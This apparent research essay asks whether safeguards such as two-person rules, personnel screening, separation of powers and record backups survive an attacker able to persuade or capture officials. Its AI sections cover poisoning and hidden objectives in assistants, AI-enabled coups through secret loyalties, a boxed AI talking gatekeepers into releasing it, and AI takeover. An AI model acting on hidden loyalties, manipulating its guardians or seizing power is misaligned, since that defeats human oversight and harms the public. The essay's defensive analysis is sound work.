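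The experiments offer some support for this idea. AI's lead over the debaters seems to have come from the speed and volume of its claims, and an assistant could check claims as fast as another AI produced them. But most of the claims were accurate, and accurate claims were about as persuasive as inaccurate ones. An assistant that only removed falsehoods would leave most of the attacker's case intact, so it would also have to point out what the attacker had left out and argue the other side. None of these experiments gave participants such an assistant, so its effect is unknown. An assistant would also do little about bribery or coercion, because a bribed or frightened official can ignore its advice.

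A more serious objection is that an assistant used by many officials becomes a weakness they all share. Bengio and colleagues describe several ways to attack an AI system, including feeding it malicious inputs, corrupting the information it relies on and tampering with its training. These attacks are particularly serious when people use the system for sensitive work. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but nobody has established whether an attacker could do this to a deployed system, and some experts think security measures will prevent it. Running the assistant on an official's own device would not help if the tampering happened before installation.

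Using different assistants would avoid the shared weakness, but it would give an attacker more chances to compromise at least one official's assistant. Suppose ten officials each rely on an assistant, and an attacker has a 5 percent chance of compromising any given one. If all ten use the same assistant, the attacker has a 5 percent chance of being able to influence all of them at once. If they use ten assistants that fail independently, the chance of compromising six or more is about 3 in a million, but the chance of compromising at least one rises to 40 percent. Real assistants would not be fully independent, because a small number of companies build the most capable models.

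Variety is therefore dangerous when any one of the ten officials can order a strike or end an emergency alone. It protects them only if the attacker must manipulate most of them, as when several people must agree to a decision.

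## Do two-person rules and personnel screening stop a compromised insider?

A two-person rule requires at least two authorized people to act together to carry out a critical action. It is meant to stop a compromised insider, a person with legitimate access who acts for an attacker because they were bribed, coerced, deceived or persuaded. The rule works well against someone acting alone, but much less well when the attacker can compromise both people in the same way, as armed robbers did at a Belfast bank in 2004. Screening keeps some unreliable people out of sensitive jobs, but many insiders are compromised only after years at work, and colleagues who notice often say nothing.

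### How the rule works

Armed forces routinely apply the two-person rule when they handle nuclear weapons. Nobody may be alone with a weapon, and each of the two people must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In US missile launch centers, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, at positions too far apart for one person to reach both. Russia's nuclear guard forces use a three-person version, according to *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004).

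Two-person rules apply to the people who carry out orders. The US president alone can order a nuclear strike. If an attacker deceives the president into ordering one, the launch crew receives a valid order, so requiring two people to turn keys offers little protection.

Software can enforce a similar rule by splitting a secret. Suppose a secret number unlocks a system. A computer draws a straight line on a graph that crosses the vertical axis at that number, and gives each of three officers a different point on the line. Any two of them can redraw the line and read off the secret. An attacker who persuades only one officer to hand over a point learns nothing about the secret, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. However, an attacker who controls the machine that combines the points gets the secret.

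### The Personnel Reliability Program

The US Defense Department also tries to make each person harder to compromise. Its Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) covers people who work with nuclear weapons, the nuclear material inside them, or the systems that command them. These people must be mentally stable and alert, technically competent, and reliable, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025). The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Regulation* (2006) states that the program aims to select and keep "only the most reliable people".

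Before anyone begins nuclear duty, a certifying official, usually their commander, must approve them. Monitoring continues for as long as they hold the job. Colón-Francia and Fortner (2014) explain in *AF improves its personnel reliability program* that commanders constantly assess their staff and that the standards apply off duty as well as on. A commander who loses confidence in someone can suspend or withdraw their certification.

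An older U.S. Air Force instruction requires annual statistics on certifications and decertifications among civilians and contractors. Decertification figures are hard to interpret because a high number could mean that commanders were vigilant or that recruiters chose badly, and the figures don't show how many dangerous people stayed in their jobs.

Personnel screening has missed people in violent crisis. *NC3 Insider Threats* (Schouten, 2019) describes Herbert Abrams's study of the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, which held 1,700 nuclear weapons around 1990. About 1,000 of its 5,000 service members were certified under the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP). In a single year, certified members committed two murders, a murder-suicide and a suicide. Schouten calls such programs "imperfect solutions". Someone who calmly works for an attacker may be even harder to spot.

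Hiring checks cannot catch people who turn later, and Schouten notes that these seem to be more common than people who join to do harm. Leonid Smirnov had worked at a Russian nuclear facility for many years before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. Insiders' motives also vary. In a 1990 study of 62 insider crimes outside the nuclear industry, money motivated 85 percent of insiders who conspired with outsiders. But among Americans who spied between 1990 and 2007, only 7 percent did it for money alone and 57 percent had divided loyalties, so a check on their finances would have missed many of them.

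### Why a third guardian may add little

Suppose an attacker has a 5 percent chance of turning any given guardian. If the risks are independent, the chance of turning both members of a pair is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. Adding a third guardian would cut the chance of turning all of them to about 0.01 percent.

But guardians often share weaknesses. They may have had the same training, trust the same adviser, or fear the same gang. Let *p* be the chance of turning one guardian and *s* the share of that risk that comes from a common cause affecting all of them. For small risks, the chance that all *n* guardians fail is roughly

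*sp* + ((1 − *s*)*p*)^*n*.

If a fifth of each guardian's 5 percent risk comes from a common cause, that cause makes all the guardians fail together 1 percent of the time, however many there are. Two guardians then both fail about 1.16 percent of the time, and three all fail about 1.01 percent of the time.

The table also shows how often each rule would block a legitimate order if each guardian independently had a 5 percent chance of being absent or wrongly refusing.

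| People who must agree | Attacker succeeds, independent risks | Attacker succeeds, one-fifth of risk shared | Legitimate order blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Both of two | 0.25% | 1.16% | 9.8% |
| All of three | 0.01% | 1.01% | 14.3% |
| Any two of three | 0.73% | 1.5% | 0.7% |

When guardians share some risk, requiring a third signature barely hinders an attacker and blocks more legitimate orders. Making the guardians less alike would work better. If two guardians shared a tenth of their risk instead of a fifth, they would fail about 0.7 percent of the time, less often than the three guardians in the table.

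The 5 percent is only an illustration, since the persuasion experiments did not test trained guardians.

### When one cause reaches both guardians

Coercion can defeat both two-person rules and personnel screening. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes the Northern Bank robbery in Belfast, where two managers had to work together to open the vault. Thieves dressed as policemen went to the managers' homes, took their families hostage and forced both men to help them steal £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one of the men with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. No background check could have prevented the robbery, because honest people will usually protect their families.

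Persuasion or ideology can also reach two people at once. In October 1984, two of Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's bodyguards conspired to assassinate her, months after she had ordered troops against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar. Both were Sikhs. One was a long-serving favorite of hers, and the other had recently joined. Officials had strengthened security after threats to her life, but they had prepared for an attack from outside the house.

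In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, several insiders conspired in about 10 percent of the crimes. That figure doesn't measure how often a two-person rule fails, because many of the criminals probably needed no accomplice, and some might have found one if they had. When researchers surveyed nuclear security experts from most of the countries with weapons-usable material, none of the experts rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. Yet in 1998 such a group had tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, possibly enough for a bomb, from a Russian weapons facility.

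### Can more guards make things worse?

The same database attributes 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites to the guards themselves. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) warned that adding guards at US nuclear plants, as many people wanted after the attacks of September 2001, could increase the danger. Each new guard is one more person who might help an attacker. Guards may also become less careful because they expect others to act, and managers who feel safer may take greater risks.

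Carelessness is a particular problem for a two-person rule. If the second officer signs whatever the first has signed, an attacker only has to compromise the first.

How much harm extra guards do depends on how much each one is assumed to reduce the others' effectiveness. Bunn examined Sagan's illustration, in which a lone guard is 75 percent effective and each added guard makes everyone 15 percentage points less effective. If any one alert guard is enough to stop an attack, two guards stop 84 percent of attacks, four stop 76 percent, and six stop none. Bunn found it more plausible that each new guard would reduce the others' effectiveness by a fixed percentage of its current level. If that percentage is 15, five guards stop about 92 percent of attacks. If it is 5, a large enough force stops nearly all of them. He noted that nobody had published data on the real figure.

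Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) tested Sagan's ideas in a computer simulation. Security improved at first as managers hired more guards, then fell as the force grew too quickly to supervise and more infiltrators got in. Shirking made this worse. Overconfidence did not reduce security by itself, but it left the system more vulnerable to infiltrators. Because the simulation took its mechanisms from Sagan, it shows that his argument is consistent but does not measure how strong these effects are at a real plant.

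Bunn also saw an advantage of larger guard forces that Sagan had left out. A very small force may not have enough people to apply a two-person rule. If one of five guards sides with three attackers, the defenders are in serious trouble, whereas one traitor among 20 should make little difference. But a site that hires in a hurry may check recruits less carefully, and Bunn cites some evidence that this happened at US plants after 2001.

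### Choosing among many pairs

An attacker who can choose whom to approach has much better odds than one who has to turn a particular pair. Suppose any two of 20 officers can open a vault, and the attacker approaches all 20. If each officer independently has a 5 percent chance of being turned, the chance of turning at least two is 26 percent, about 100 times the chance of turning a particular pair.

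Managers could draw a new pair at random each day, so that two compromised officers could not arrange to work together. With 190 possible pairs, the two would have about a 0.5 percent chance of sharing any given shift. Over a year, though, they would have an 85 percent chance of sharing at least one. Random pairing mainly delays them, which helps only if someone finds them in the meantime.

An attacker who approaches many people also risks exposure. If half of those who refuse also report the approach, and the first report ends the plot, the attacker has only a 0.9 percent chance of recruiting two officers, even with an unlimited supply of people to try. If only one in ten of those who refuse reports it, the chance rises to 12 percent. Officers' willingness to report can therefore matter far more than requiring a third signature.

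### Warnings that nobody acted on

The record on reporting worrying behavior is poor. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure. In 97 percent of the cases, supervisors or coworkers had noticed worrying behavior beforehand, but the organization ignored it. The attacks may still have been hard to foresee, because the study looked only at saboteurs, and many harmless employees also worry their colleagues at some point.

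Some warnings were much plainer. Before US Army Major Nidal Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009, he had spent years defending suicide bombers in front of colleagues. His superiors did not remove him. Removing an officer was slow and cumbersome, the Army was short of psychiatrists like him, and they knew he would soon move to another base. All his formal evaluations were positive. When federal agents looked into his emails to a suspected terrorist, they checked those evaluations and did not interview him or anyone who worked with him.

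The nuclear industry has missed similar signs. Sharif Mobley worked at five US nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008 and told fellow union members to "look out" if a holy war came. Apparently none of them reported it, although the rules required them to. In 2010 police in Yemen arrested him for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda.

Schouten reports a survey at a large energy company that suggests why people stay silent. Employees were less likely to step in if the person they were concerned about was senior to them, if they doubted that a report would stay confidential, or if they didn't know how to make one. Many were also unsure whether they had understood what they saw. Clear, confidential reporting channels should help with most of these problems, and they cost little.

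### The anthrax letters

An insider can also do great harm without siding with an enemy. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and politicians in the United States, killing five people and infecting at least 17 others. Bunn and Sagan think the best available evidence points to Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist at the US Army's main laboratory for infectious diseases. He had no sympathy for al-Qaeda, although the letters praised Allah. He had helped develop an anthrax vaccine and may have wanted to revive interest in the threat.

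Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. The FBI had linked the spores genetically to a flask in his care. In 2011 a committee of the US National Research Council found that this evidence was consistent with the flask being the source but could not prove it, and that the science alone could not settle where the spores came from. The Justice Department also relied on other evidence, such as Ivins's late hours in the laboratory. Schouten adds that nobody has established his motives.

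If Ivins was guilty, a search for terrorist sympathizers would have missed him. A persuasive attacker could look for someone like him and encourage the belief that a dangerous act would serve the public. Requiring two people to be present whenever anyone handles the spores would not depend on knowing the motive, but it would not help if both people came to share that belief.

### Would this work against a superintelligent AI?

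In the RAND report *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater (2025) argue that such safeguards could hold even against an AI far more intelligent than any person, because any AI would still face the limits of physics, computation and information theory. In their main example, an AI called AIvan tries to intercept a message from Alice to Bob. As AIvan becomes more capable, the defenders move their keys offline, shield their equipment and adopt stronger encryption. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message and used only once, so that no amount of computing power can reveal the message without the key.

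But people still hold the key, and AIvan could try to talk them into giving it up. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is uncertain and that each attempt risks detection. They recommend splitting secrets and requiring several people to authorize an action, so that the AI would have to persuade each of them without anyone raising the alarm. If the chances of persuading each person are independent, the chance of persuading them all shrinks quickly as the number of people grows. Vermeer and Heitzenrater present all this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

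Critics answer that human attackers already defeat many of these safeguards. The Stuxnet malware, for example, reached Iranian uranium centrifuges whose control systems had no internet connection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a confined AI in informal text-only games and persuaded some of his gatekeepers to let him out, though others refused. The games are some evidence of how easily one person can be persuaded, but he faced only one gatekeeper at a time, so they don't show whether a second would have stopped him.

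The critics also object that too many systems need protection, including weapons, power plants and water supplies. If 1,000 systems each had two independent guardians with a 5 percent chance of turning, an attacker who tried every system would have a 92 percent chance of getting into at least one. Four independent guardians per system would lower that to about 0.6 percent. But if each system also had a 1 percent chance of a common cause that turned all its guardians, at least one system would almost certainly fall, however many guardians each had. A highly persuasive AI might be such a cause, because it could make the same argument to everyone.

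Vermeer and Heitzenrater's proposal therefore looks most promising for a small number of systems whose guardians differ from one another and quickly report suspicious approaches. Rolling it out to thousands of systems could also take years, which defenders may not have if AI improves quickly.

### What these protections cost

Requiring a second person causes delay, which is harmful when the threat is growing quickly, as in an outbreak. One way to limit delay is to require two people only for irreversible actions, such as releasing a weapon, and to let either of them stop the action alone. That works only where stopping is safe. If one official could halt an emergency vaccination program alone, an attacker would need to compromise only that official.

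Screening can remove many harmless employees. Suppose 10 of 10,000 employees are dangerous, and checks catch eight of them but wrongly flag 5 percent of everyone else. The organization would remove about 500 harmless people to catch the eight. Schouten lists low certification rates among the problems of the US nuclear workforce and fears that a shortage of qualified people could push the program to lower its standards.

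Monitoring is also intrusive. Effective screening needs access to medical records, and staff who fear losing their certification may hide an illness or avoid treatment. Wrongful removals could create the threat the program is meant to prevent. In the study of computer sabotage, 92 percent of the attacks followed a bad event at work, such as a demotion, transfer or dismissal. Bunn and Sagan recommend handling complaints fairly, which they consider neither difficult nor expensive.

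People also stop following rules that seem pointless or get in their way. On a visit to a Russian nuclear institute, Bunn learned that staff switched off a sensitive radiation detector every Thursday because work in the building next door kept triggering it. Any employee who wanted to steal nuclear material would have known that the detector was off that day.

Leaders can also set rules aside. When officials suggested moving Indira Gandhi's Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter, she refused and asked how she could then claim to be secular. Her objection was serious, because the plan treated every Sikh guard as a suspect. But the decision was hers to make, and a leader under an attacker's control could use the same authority to dismiss an honest guardian or abolish the two-person rule.

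## Can separation of powers survive the capture of top officials?

A leader who can dismiss the officials meant to guard against abuses of power, and rewrite their rules, is most dangerous when nobody else has the authority to object. Separation of powers gives that authority to people outside the leader's office. In December 2024, it allowed South Korea's legislature to overturn the president's declaration of martial law within hours. But in Germany in 1933, a new government used mostly legal steps to remove each office that could have stopped it. Many countries have recovered from turns toward autocracy, though often only briefly. Replacing soldiers and officials with AI could make recovery rarer.

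### A defense that expects bad officials

James Madison explained the reasoning behind separation of powers in Federalist 51, a 1788 essay supporting the US Constitution. He argued that governments need controls because the people who run them aren't angels. He wanted to give the members of each branch "the necessary constitutional means and personal motives" to resist the others. A judge who cares about her court's authority will defend it against a president even if she isn't especially virtuous. Madison also wanted the members of each branch to have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others.

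Officials in each branch can block, expose or undo the actions of the other branches. The US Congress can refuse to pay for a president's plan, question officials under oath, repeal laws and remove the president. Courts can suspend an order before it takes effect, make the government produce evidence and strike the order down. The president can veto bills, and federal prosecutors can charge corrupt legislators and judges.

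None of these powers depends on knowing why an official is misbehaving. Congress can remove a president who acts from ambition, from fear of blackmail or from misplaced trust in an AI. The defense can therefore work against an attacker nobody has identified.

But a president may act before legislators can meet. Members of different branches may also belong to the same party or rely on the same adviser or reports, so a single cause could make several branches fail at once. And a captured official may get to appoint their own overseers.

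### Six hours in Seoul

At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television. A decree then banned all activity by political parties and the National Assembly, South Korea's parliament. Under the constitution, a majority of the Assembly's 300 members could demand an end to martial law, so the outcome depended on whether 151 of them could meet and vote before troops stopped them.

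Police blockaded the building, and some members had to climb over a wall. Soldiers broke windows and entered at about 00:36. The session opened at 00:48, and two minutes later Yoon ordered commanders to break down the doors and drag the members out. At 01:02 the 190 members present voted unanimously to end martial law. The troops began to withdraw nine minutes later, and the cabinet lifted martial law at 04:30.

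If 40 of those 190 members had been kept out, the motion would have failed. The Constitutional Court later credited the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively, according to a translation of its verdict, *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*. Some troops on their way to seize an election commission building slowed down or stopped at rest areas. The deputy head of the intelligence service refused to help arrest politicians.

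Yoon had used his power of appointment to prepare for martial law. In March 2024 his defense minister had objected when Yoon talked of declaring it. By September Yoon had replaced the minister with Kim Yong-hyun, who urged Yoon to go ahead. But Yoon had not replaced everyone further down the chain of command.

Removing Yoon took four months and nearly failed. The first impeachment motion failed because most of his party boycotted the vote. The second passed with 204 votes, four more than it needed. The Constitutional Court, which had to confirm the impeachment, then had only six of its nine judges. Removal required six votes, so any one of them could have kept Yoon in office. When the acting president refused to fill the vacancies, the Assembly impeached him too, and his replacement appointed two judges. All eight voted to remove Yoon. The presidential office lowered its flag 20 minutes later,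 according to *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*.

### Germany's legal steps

Adolf Hitler became Germany's chancellor on 30 January 1933 at the head of a coalition. Over the next 18 months his government removed the means of reversing its actions.

| Date | Step | What it removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 1933 | President Hindenburg dissolves the Reichstag, the national parliament | The body that could cancel emergency decrees |
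| 28 February 1933 | Emergency decree after a fire at the Reichstag | Press freedom, protection from arbitrary arrest, and the independence of the states |
| 23–24 March 1933 | Enabling Act | The need for parliament's consent to new laws |
| 7 April 1933 | Civil service law | Jewish officials and political opponents in government jobs |
| 14 July 1933 | Ban on new parties, after the existing ones had dissolved or been outlawed | Legal opposition |
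| 24 April 1934 | New People's Court | The supreme court's control of treason trials |
| 2 August 1934 | Hitler takes over the presidency when Hindenburg dies | The only office that could dismiss him |

Germany's constitution let the Reichstag cancel an emergency decree, much as South Korea's let the Assembly end martial law. But no Reichstag was sitting when Hindenburg signed the fire decree. By the time a new one met in March, police had arrested the Communist members or driven them into hiding. The national government had also used the decree to take over state governments, which sent the delegates to the second chamber. That chamber then approved the Enabling Act unanimously.

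The Enabling Act allowed the cabinet to make laws, even unconstitutional ones, without parliament. It needed a two-thirds majority and passed the Reichstag by 444 votes to 94, with Nazi stormtroopers in the building. The Catholic Centre Party voted for it after Hitler promised to respect certain rights. If the party had voted against it, about 69 percent of those present would still have been in favor, because so many opponents were missing. The remaining opponents might have stayed away to prevent a quorum, but the Reichstag had just changed its rules to count members absent without permission as present.

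The supreme court still showed some independence in December 1933, when it acquitted four of the five men on trial for the Reichstag fire. The government responded by giving treason cases to the People's Court. Nobody inside Germany managed to reverse any of this, and the regime lasted until Allied armies defeated it in 1945.

Yoon's plan was obvious as soon as he announced it, and his opponents already held a majority in a sitting parliament. A patient attacker would take smaller steps and first target the institutions that could reverse later steps. *Alarm or Caution?* (Somer and McCoy, 2026) shows that such steps are hard to recognize, using the example of a 2010 referendum in Turkey. The government put 26 constitutional amendments to voters as a single package. Most were uncontroversial reforms, but several opened the way to filling the courts with loyalists. Many supporters of democracy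 voted for the package under the slogan "Insufficient but Yes".

### How often do countries recover?

Most of the evidence comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg that scores countries' electoral democracy from 0 to 1. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo et al., 2024) uses these scores to identify episodes of "autocratization". An episode begins when a country's score falls by at least 0.01 in a year, and counts only if the total fall reaches 0.10. It ends when the score rises clearly or stops falling for five years. If a rise of at least 0.10 begins within five years of the end of the decline, the paper calls the whole episode a turnaround.

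By 2022, 98 of the 204 finished declines since 1900 (48 percent) had turned around. On average, the turn came about five years after the decline began. Among declines since the mid-1990s, 70 percent (32 of 46) had turned around.

A turnaround doesn't have to end in democracy. After a coup in 1930, Argentina's score fell from 0.50 to 0.11 and recovered only to 0.28, but this still counts as a turnaround. The definition also leaves out some real recoveries. Argentina returned to democracy after the military dictatorship of 1976 to 1983, but this return doesn't count because the recovery began six years after the decline had stopped.

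A 2025 policy brief from V-Dem covers only the 99 declines that started in democracies between 1900 and 2023. Democracy broke down in roughly 80 percent of them, and 46 percent were reversed after a breakdown. Independent courts, fair elections and united oppositions often helped, but legislatures could do very little once a decline had begun. South Korea's Assembly may have succeeded because it faced a sudden attack rather than a gradual one.

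No democracy, with the possible exception of Bolivia, has returned to its former level after a decline that lasted more than ten years. This doesn't prove that delay prevents recovery, since weak autocrats probably fall early and leave only the strong ones in power. But delay gives autocrats time to appoint more of the officials who oversee them.

Poland's Law and Justice party replaced judges on the Constitutional Tribunal with loyalists after it won power in 2015. The party lost power in 2023, but *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) reports that the tribunal has obstructed the new government's efforts to make public media independent. Removing loyalists lawfully is slow, and removing them unlawfully weakens the rule of law that the new government wants to restore.

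Long, staggered terms can slow this kind of capture. In 2024, Germany amended its constitution so that only a two-thirds majority can change its Constitutional Court's 16 seats or 12-year terms. If the terms ended at regular intervals, a government that chose every new judge would need almost seven years to appoint a majority. Successful reversals have taken about six years on average, so voters might remove such a government before then.

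### Why past recoveries may be a poor guide

Many democratic recoveries don't last. Bianchi and colleagues count 21 cases since 1994 in which a country went from democracy to autocracy and back. Five of these recoveries ended in 2022, too late to judge, and only two of the other 16 kept their regained level of democracy for five years. The test is strict, because it counts a fall of just over 0.05 in a country's democracy score as failure, about half the fall V-Dem requires to record a new episode of autocratization. But even the two countries that passed, Mali and Malawi, stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

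Somer and McCoy apply a different test to 25 countries where elected governments have eroded democracy since 1990. Only four regained their original quality of democracy, and only Sri Lanka has sustained it for more than five years. Several of the others began to recover too recently to judge.

The 70 percent figure also leaves out 40 declines that were still under way in 2022. Nord and colleagues suggest that about 28 of these could turn around if the recent trend continues. But declines that turn around quickly also finish quickly, so the finished ones probably overstate how often declines turn around. If none of the 40 turned around, the share since the mid-1990s would fall to 37 percent (32 of 86).

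Some past recoveries also depended on outside help. Many of the turnarounds of the 1940s took place in European countries that Allied armies freed from German occupation. If an attacker captured every powerful government at once, none would be left to mount such a rescue. Foreign help is becoming scarcer even against ordinary autocrats, because several Western governments have cut their support for democracy abroad.

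### Replacing the people who could refuse

Every autocrat so far has needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that sufficiently capable AI could remove this need. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and civil servants, a leader could make them loyal to the leader alone. Someone at an AI company could also give them secret loyalties before the government began using them. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to design weapons, break into computers and plan a coup. AXRP interviewed Davidson about the report in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

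Recruiting many people to a coup is hard because each decides separately. Suppose a coup needs ten commanders, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of obeying. The chance that all ten obey is only 11 percent. If ten copies of one AI model replace them, each with the same 80 percent chance of obeying, and the copies all decide alike, the chance that all ten obey is 80 percent. This uniformity could also help the defenders, because if the model reliably refused, every copy would refuse and the coup would fail.

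Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers and governments to set rules against using AI to help with a coup, and to train AI systems to follow those rules. Independent auditors would look for secret loyalties, and better security would make them harder to insert. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers, so that no one could control all of it through one hidden loyalty. Developers would share powerful capabilities with several independent groups, which could include legislators and courts, so that no office had an overwhelming advantage.

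One objection is that armed forces will keep people in command for many years, and that a coup would fail without their cooperation. This is a good reason to doubt that the danger is immediate. But rival militaries may push each other to automate, and a leader would only need to replace enough soldiers to defeat or bypass those who refuse to take part.

It is also hard to decide which orders an AI should refuse. An AI that only followed the law would have carried out much of what Hitler's government did after the Enabling Act, while one that judged for itself which laws were legitimate would hold political power that nobody had given it. A narrower rule, such as never helping to arrest legislators or keep them from meeting unless a court has approved, might avoid the worst of both problems. That rule would have protected the vote in Seoul, but not a parliament that had already given up its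 powers under pressure.

Sharing powerful AI more widely also gives criminals more chances to steal or misuse it. Developers could reduce this risk by letting courts and legislatures use a system without handing over the model itself, but those institutions would then depend on the developer.

Some people worry more about AI seizing power for itself than about people using AI to seize power. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* accepts that an AI would seem to be under control if it seized a country and handed it to the person who ordered the coup. But the commenter expects an attempted coup to make an AI takeover easier, because the plotters would have to trust their AI and could not easily use people to supervise it. If so, safeguards against human plotters would also protect against AI systems acting on their own.

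These safeguards all depend on accurate information. Before Yoon's declaration, some special forces units heard only that the situation with North Korea was serious. An AI commander that received only convincing reports of an invasion would have had no reason to refuse orders.

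## Can corrupted shared information be repaired?

Shared information is the records, news, measurements and expert judgments a society uses to make joint decisions. An attacker can corrupt records, people's beliefs about the facts, or their ability to tell true evidence from false. Records are the easiest to repair, if someone notices the damage while a clean copy still exists. Correcting a false belief usually weakens it but doesn't remove it entirely. Losing the ability to judge evidence would be worse, because people need that ability to notice and repair the other damage. Experiments so far have found only limited forms of this loss.

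### Restoring records

Ransomware attackers tell their victims about the attack because they want payment. But if an attacker secretly changed patients' blood types in a database, the computers would keep running normally. Staff would notice only when a record conflicted with something outside the database, such as a new blood test.

To repair the records, the hospital needs an old copy and a way to show that nobody has altered it. Software can calculate a short fingerprint, called a hash, from any file, and changing a single character changes the hash. If the hospital keeps the hashes where the attacker can't reach them, staff can later recalculate them from the old copy and compare. A match shows that the copy hasn't changed since the hospital saved it, though the information may already have been wrong then.

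Suppose the hospital saves a copy of its records every night and deletes each copy after 90 days. If staff discover the corruption 30 days after it began, they have about 60 copies from before the attack. They can restore the latest of these, then check and re-enter a month of genuine changes. If they discover it after 120 days, their oldest copy dates from a month after the corruption began, so all 90 copies contain false entries and pass the fingerprint check.

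The hospital could avoid this cheaply by also keeping one copy a month for seven years, or 84 copies. After 120 days, it would still have a clean copy made no more than about a month before the attack. Repair would still be slow, because staff would have to separate four or five months of genuine entries from the false ones.

Regular audits make it more likely that someone notices corruption while clean backups still exist. Suppose an attacker changes 50 of 100,000 patient records, and each month auditors compare 500 randomly chosen records with paper originals. They have a 53 percent chance of finding at least one altered record within three months, and a 95 percent chance within a year. Keeping backups for a year instead of 90 days therefore helps as much as checking four times as many records each month.

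When no clean copy survives, people can sometimes collect the information again. Officials can recount paper ballots, and surveyors can remeasure a boundary. But nobody can now measure how many people had a disease last March unless a laboratory kept samples.

### What corrections leave behind

Beliefs can't be restored from a backup, so repairing a false belief means giving people evidence, which they may not accept. Psychologists call the effect that false information still has after a correction "continued influence". Suppose a false report raises people's average confidence in a claim from 20 to 60 on a 100-point scale, and a correction lowers it to 30. The correction has removed 30 of the 40 points that the report added, so *r*, the share of the damage repaired, is 75 percent, and the remaining 10 points are continued influence.

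Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections do not, on average, entirely remove the effect of a falsehood. The remaining influence was small (a correlation of −0.05) and only just statistically significant. But corrections worked less well if people had heard the falsehood many times, if it came from a credible source, or if the correction came late. A patient attacker could arrange all three conditions. Corrections worked better when the source of the falsehood delivered them, which an attacker is unlikely to do.

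Laboratory studies may also make correction look easier than it is. Walter and Murphy found in *How to Unring the Bell* that corrections had a moderate effect overall, but that real-world falsehoods were harder to correct than ones researchers had made up. Political falsehoods were harder to correct than those about health.

Researchers have disagreed about whether corrections work at all for scientific topics. An influential 2023 meta-analysis concluded that attempts to debunk science-related misinformation were, on average, unsuccessful. In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) attributed this result to pooling measures of how far a correction reduces belief with measures of how much of the falsehood's effect remains. In the example above, pooling would offset the 30 points removed with the 10 that remain, making a fairly successful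 correction look weaker.

In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defended the pooling in their 2023 analysis because they wanted to know whether corrections eliminate belief in a falsehood, a higher standard than reducing it. They put the effect of corrections alone at 0.39 standard deviations, so both sides agree that corrections help. The true effect may be smaller, because they saw signs that researchers had left studies of ineffective corrections unpublished.

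### Corrections by AI

A conversation with an AI can change beliefs more than most corrections do. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Participants then chatted for about eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that the researchers had instructed to respond to that evidence and change the participants' minds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average and had not rebounded two months later. Even people with deeply entrenched beliefs changed their views somewhat.

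The journal *Science* has since warned readers about the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* says the researchers found that they had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data on 2,044 believers and still report a drop of about 20 percent that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the results in two of their own experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

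*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested why the conversations work by changing one feature at a time in two experiments with 2,193 participants. In one experiment, the standard conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.4 points for people who discussed an unrelated topic. A single tailored message achieved about 79 percent of the effect. In the other experiment, telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them made no clear difference. Telling the AI not to use facts or reasoned arguments shrank the drop from 10.9 points to 3.8. These comparisons could detect only large differences, so other features may have small effects.

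In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, the psychologist Robbie Sutton argues that the needs that drew people to a theory remain after the conversation and that most participants still believed the theory. The later experiments support his second point. Even in the more successful one, only 23 percent of those who had leaned toward believing the theory ended up leaning against it.

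Corrections also need good evidence, which people have spent decades collecting for old conspiracy theories. After the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, researchers tested a similar chatbot on 1,514 people with conspiratorial beliefs about these events, while few facts were available. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports that the chatbot lowered belief by only about seven points more than an unrelated chat did. It still did far better than a fact sheet. If an attacker corrupted the records as well as people's beliefs, good evidence about a new event might never arrive, which could make the event permanently hard to explain.

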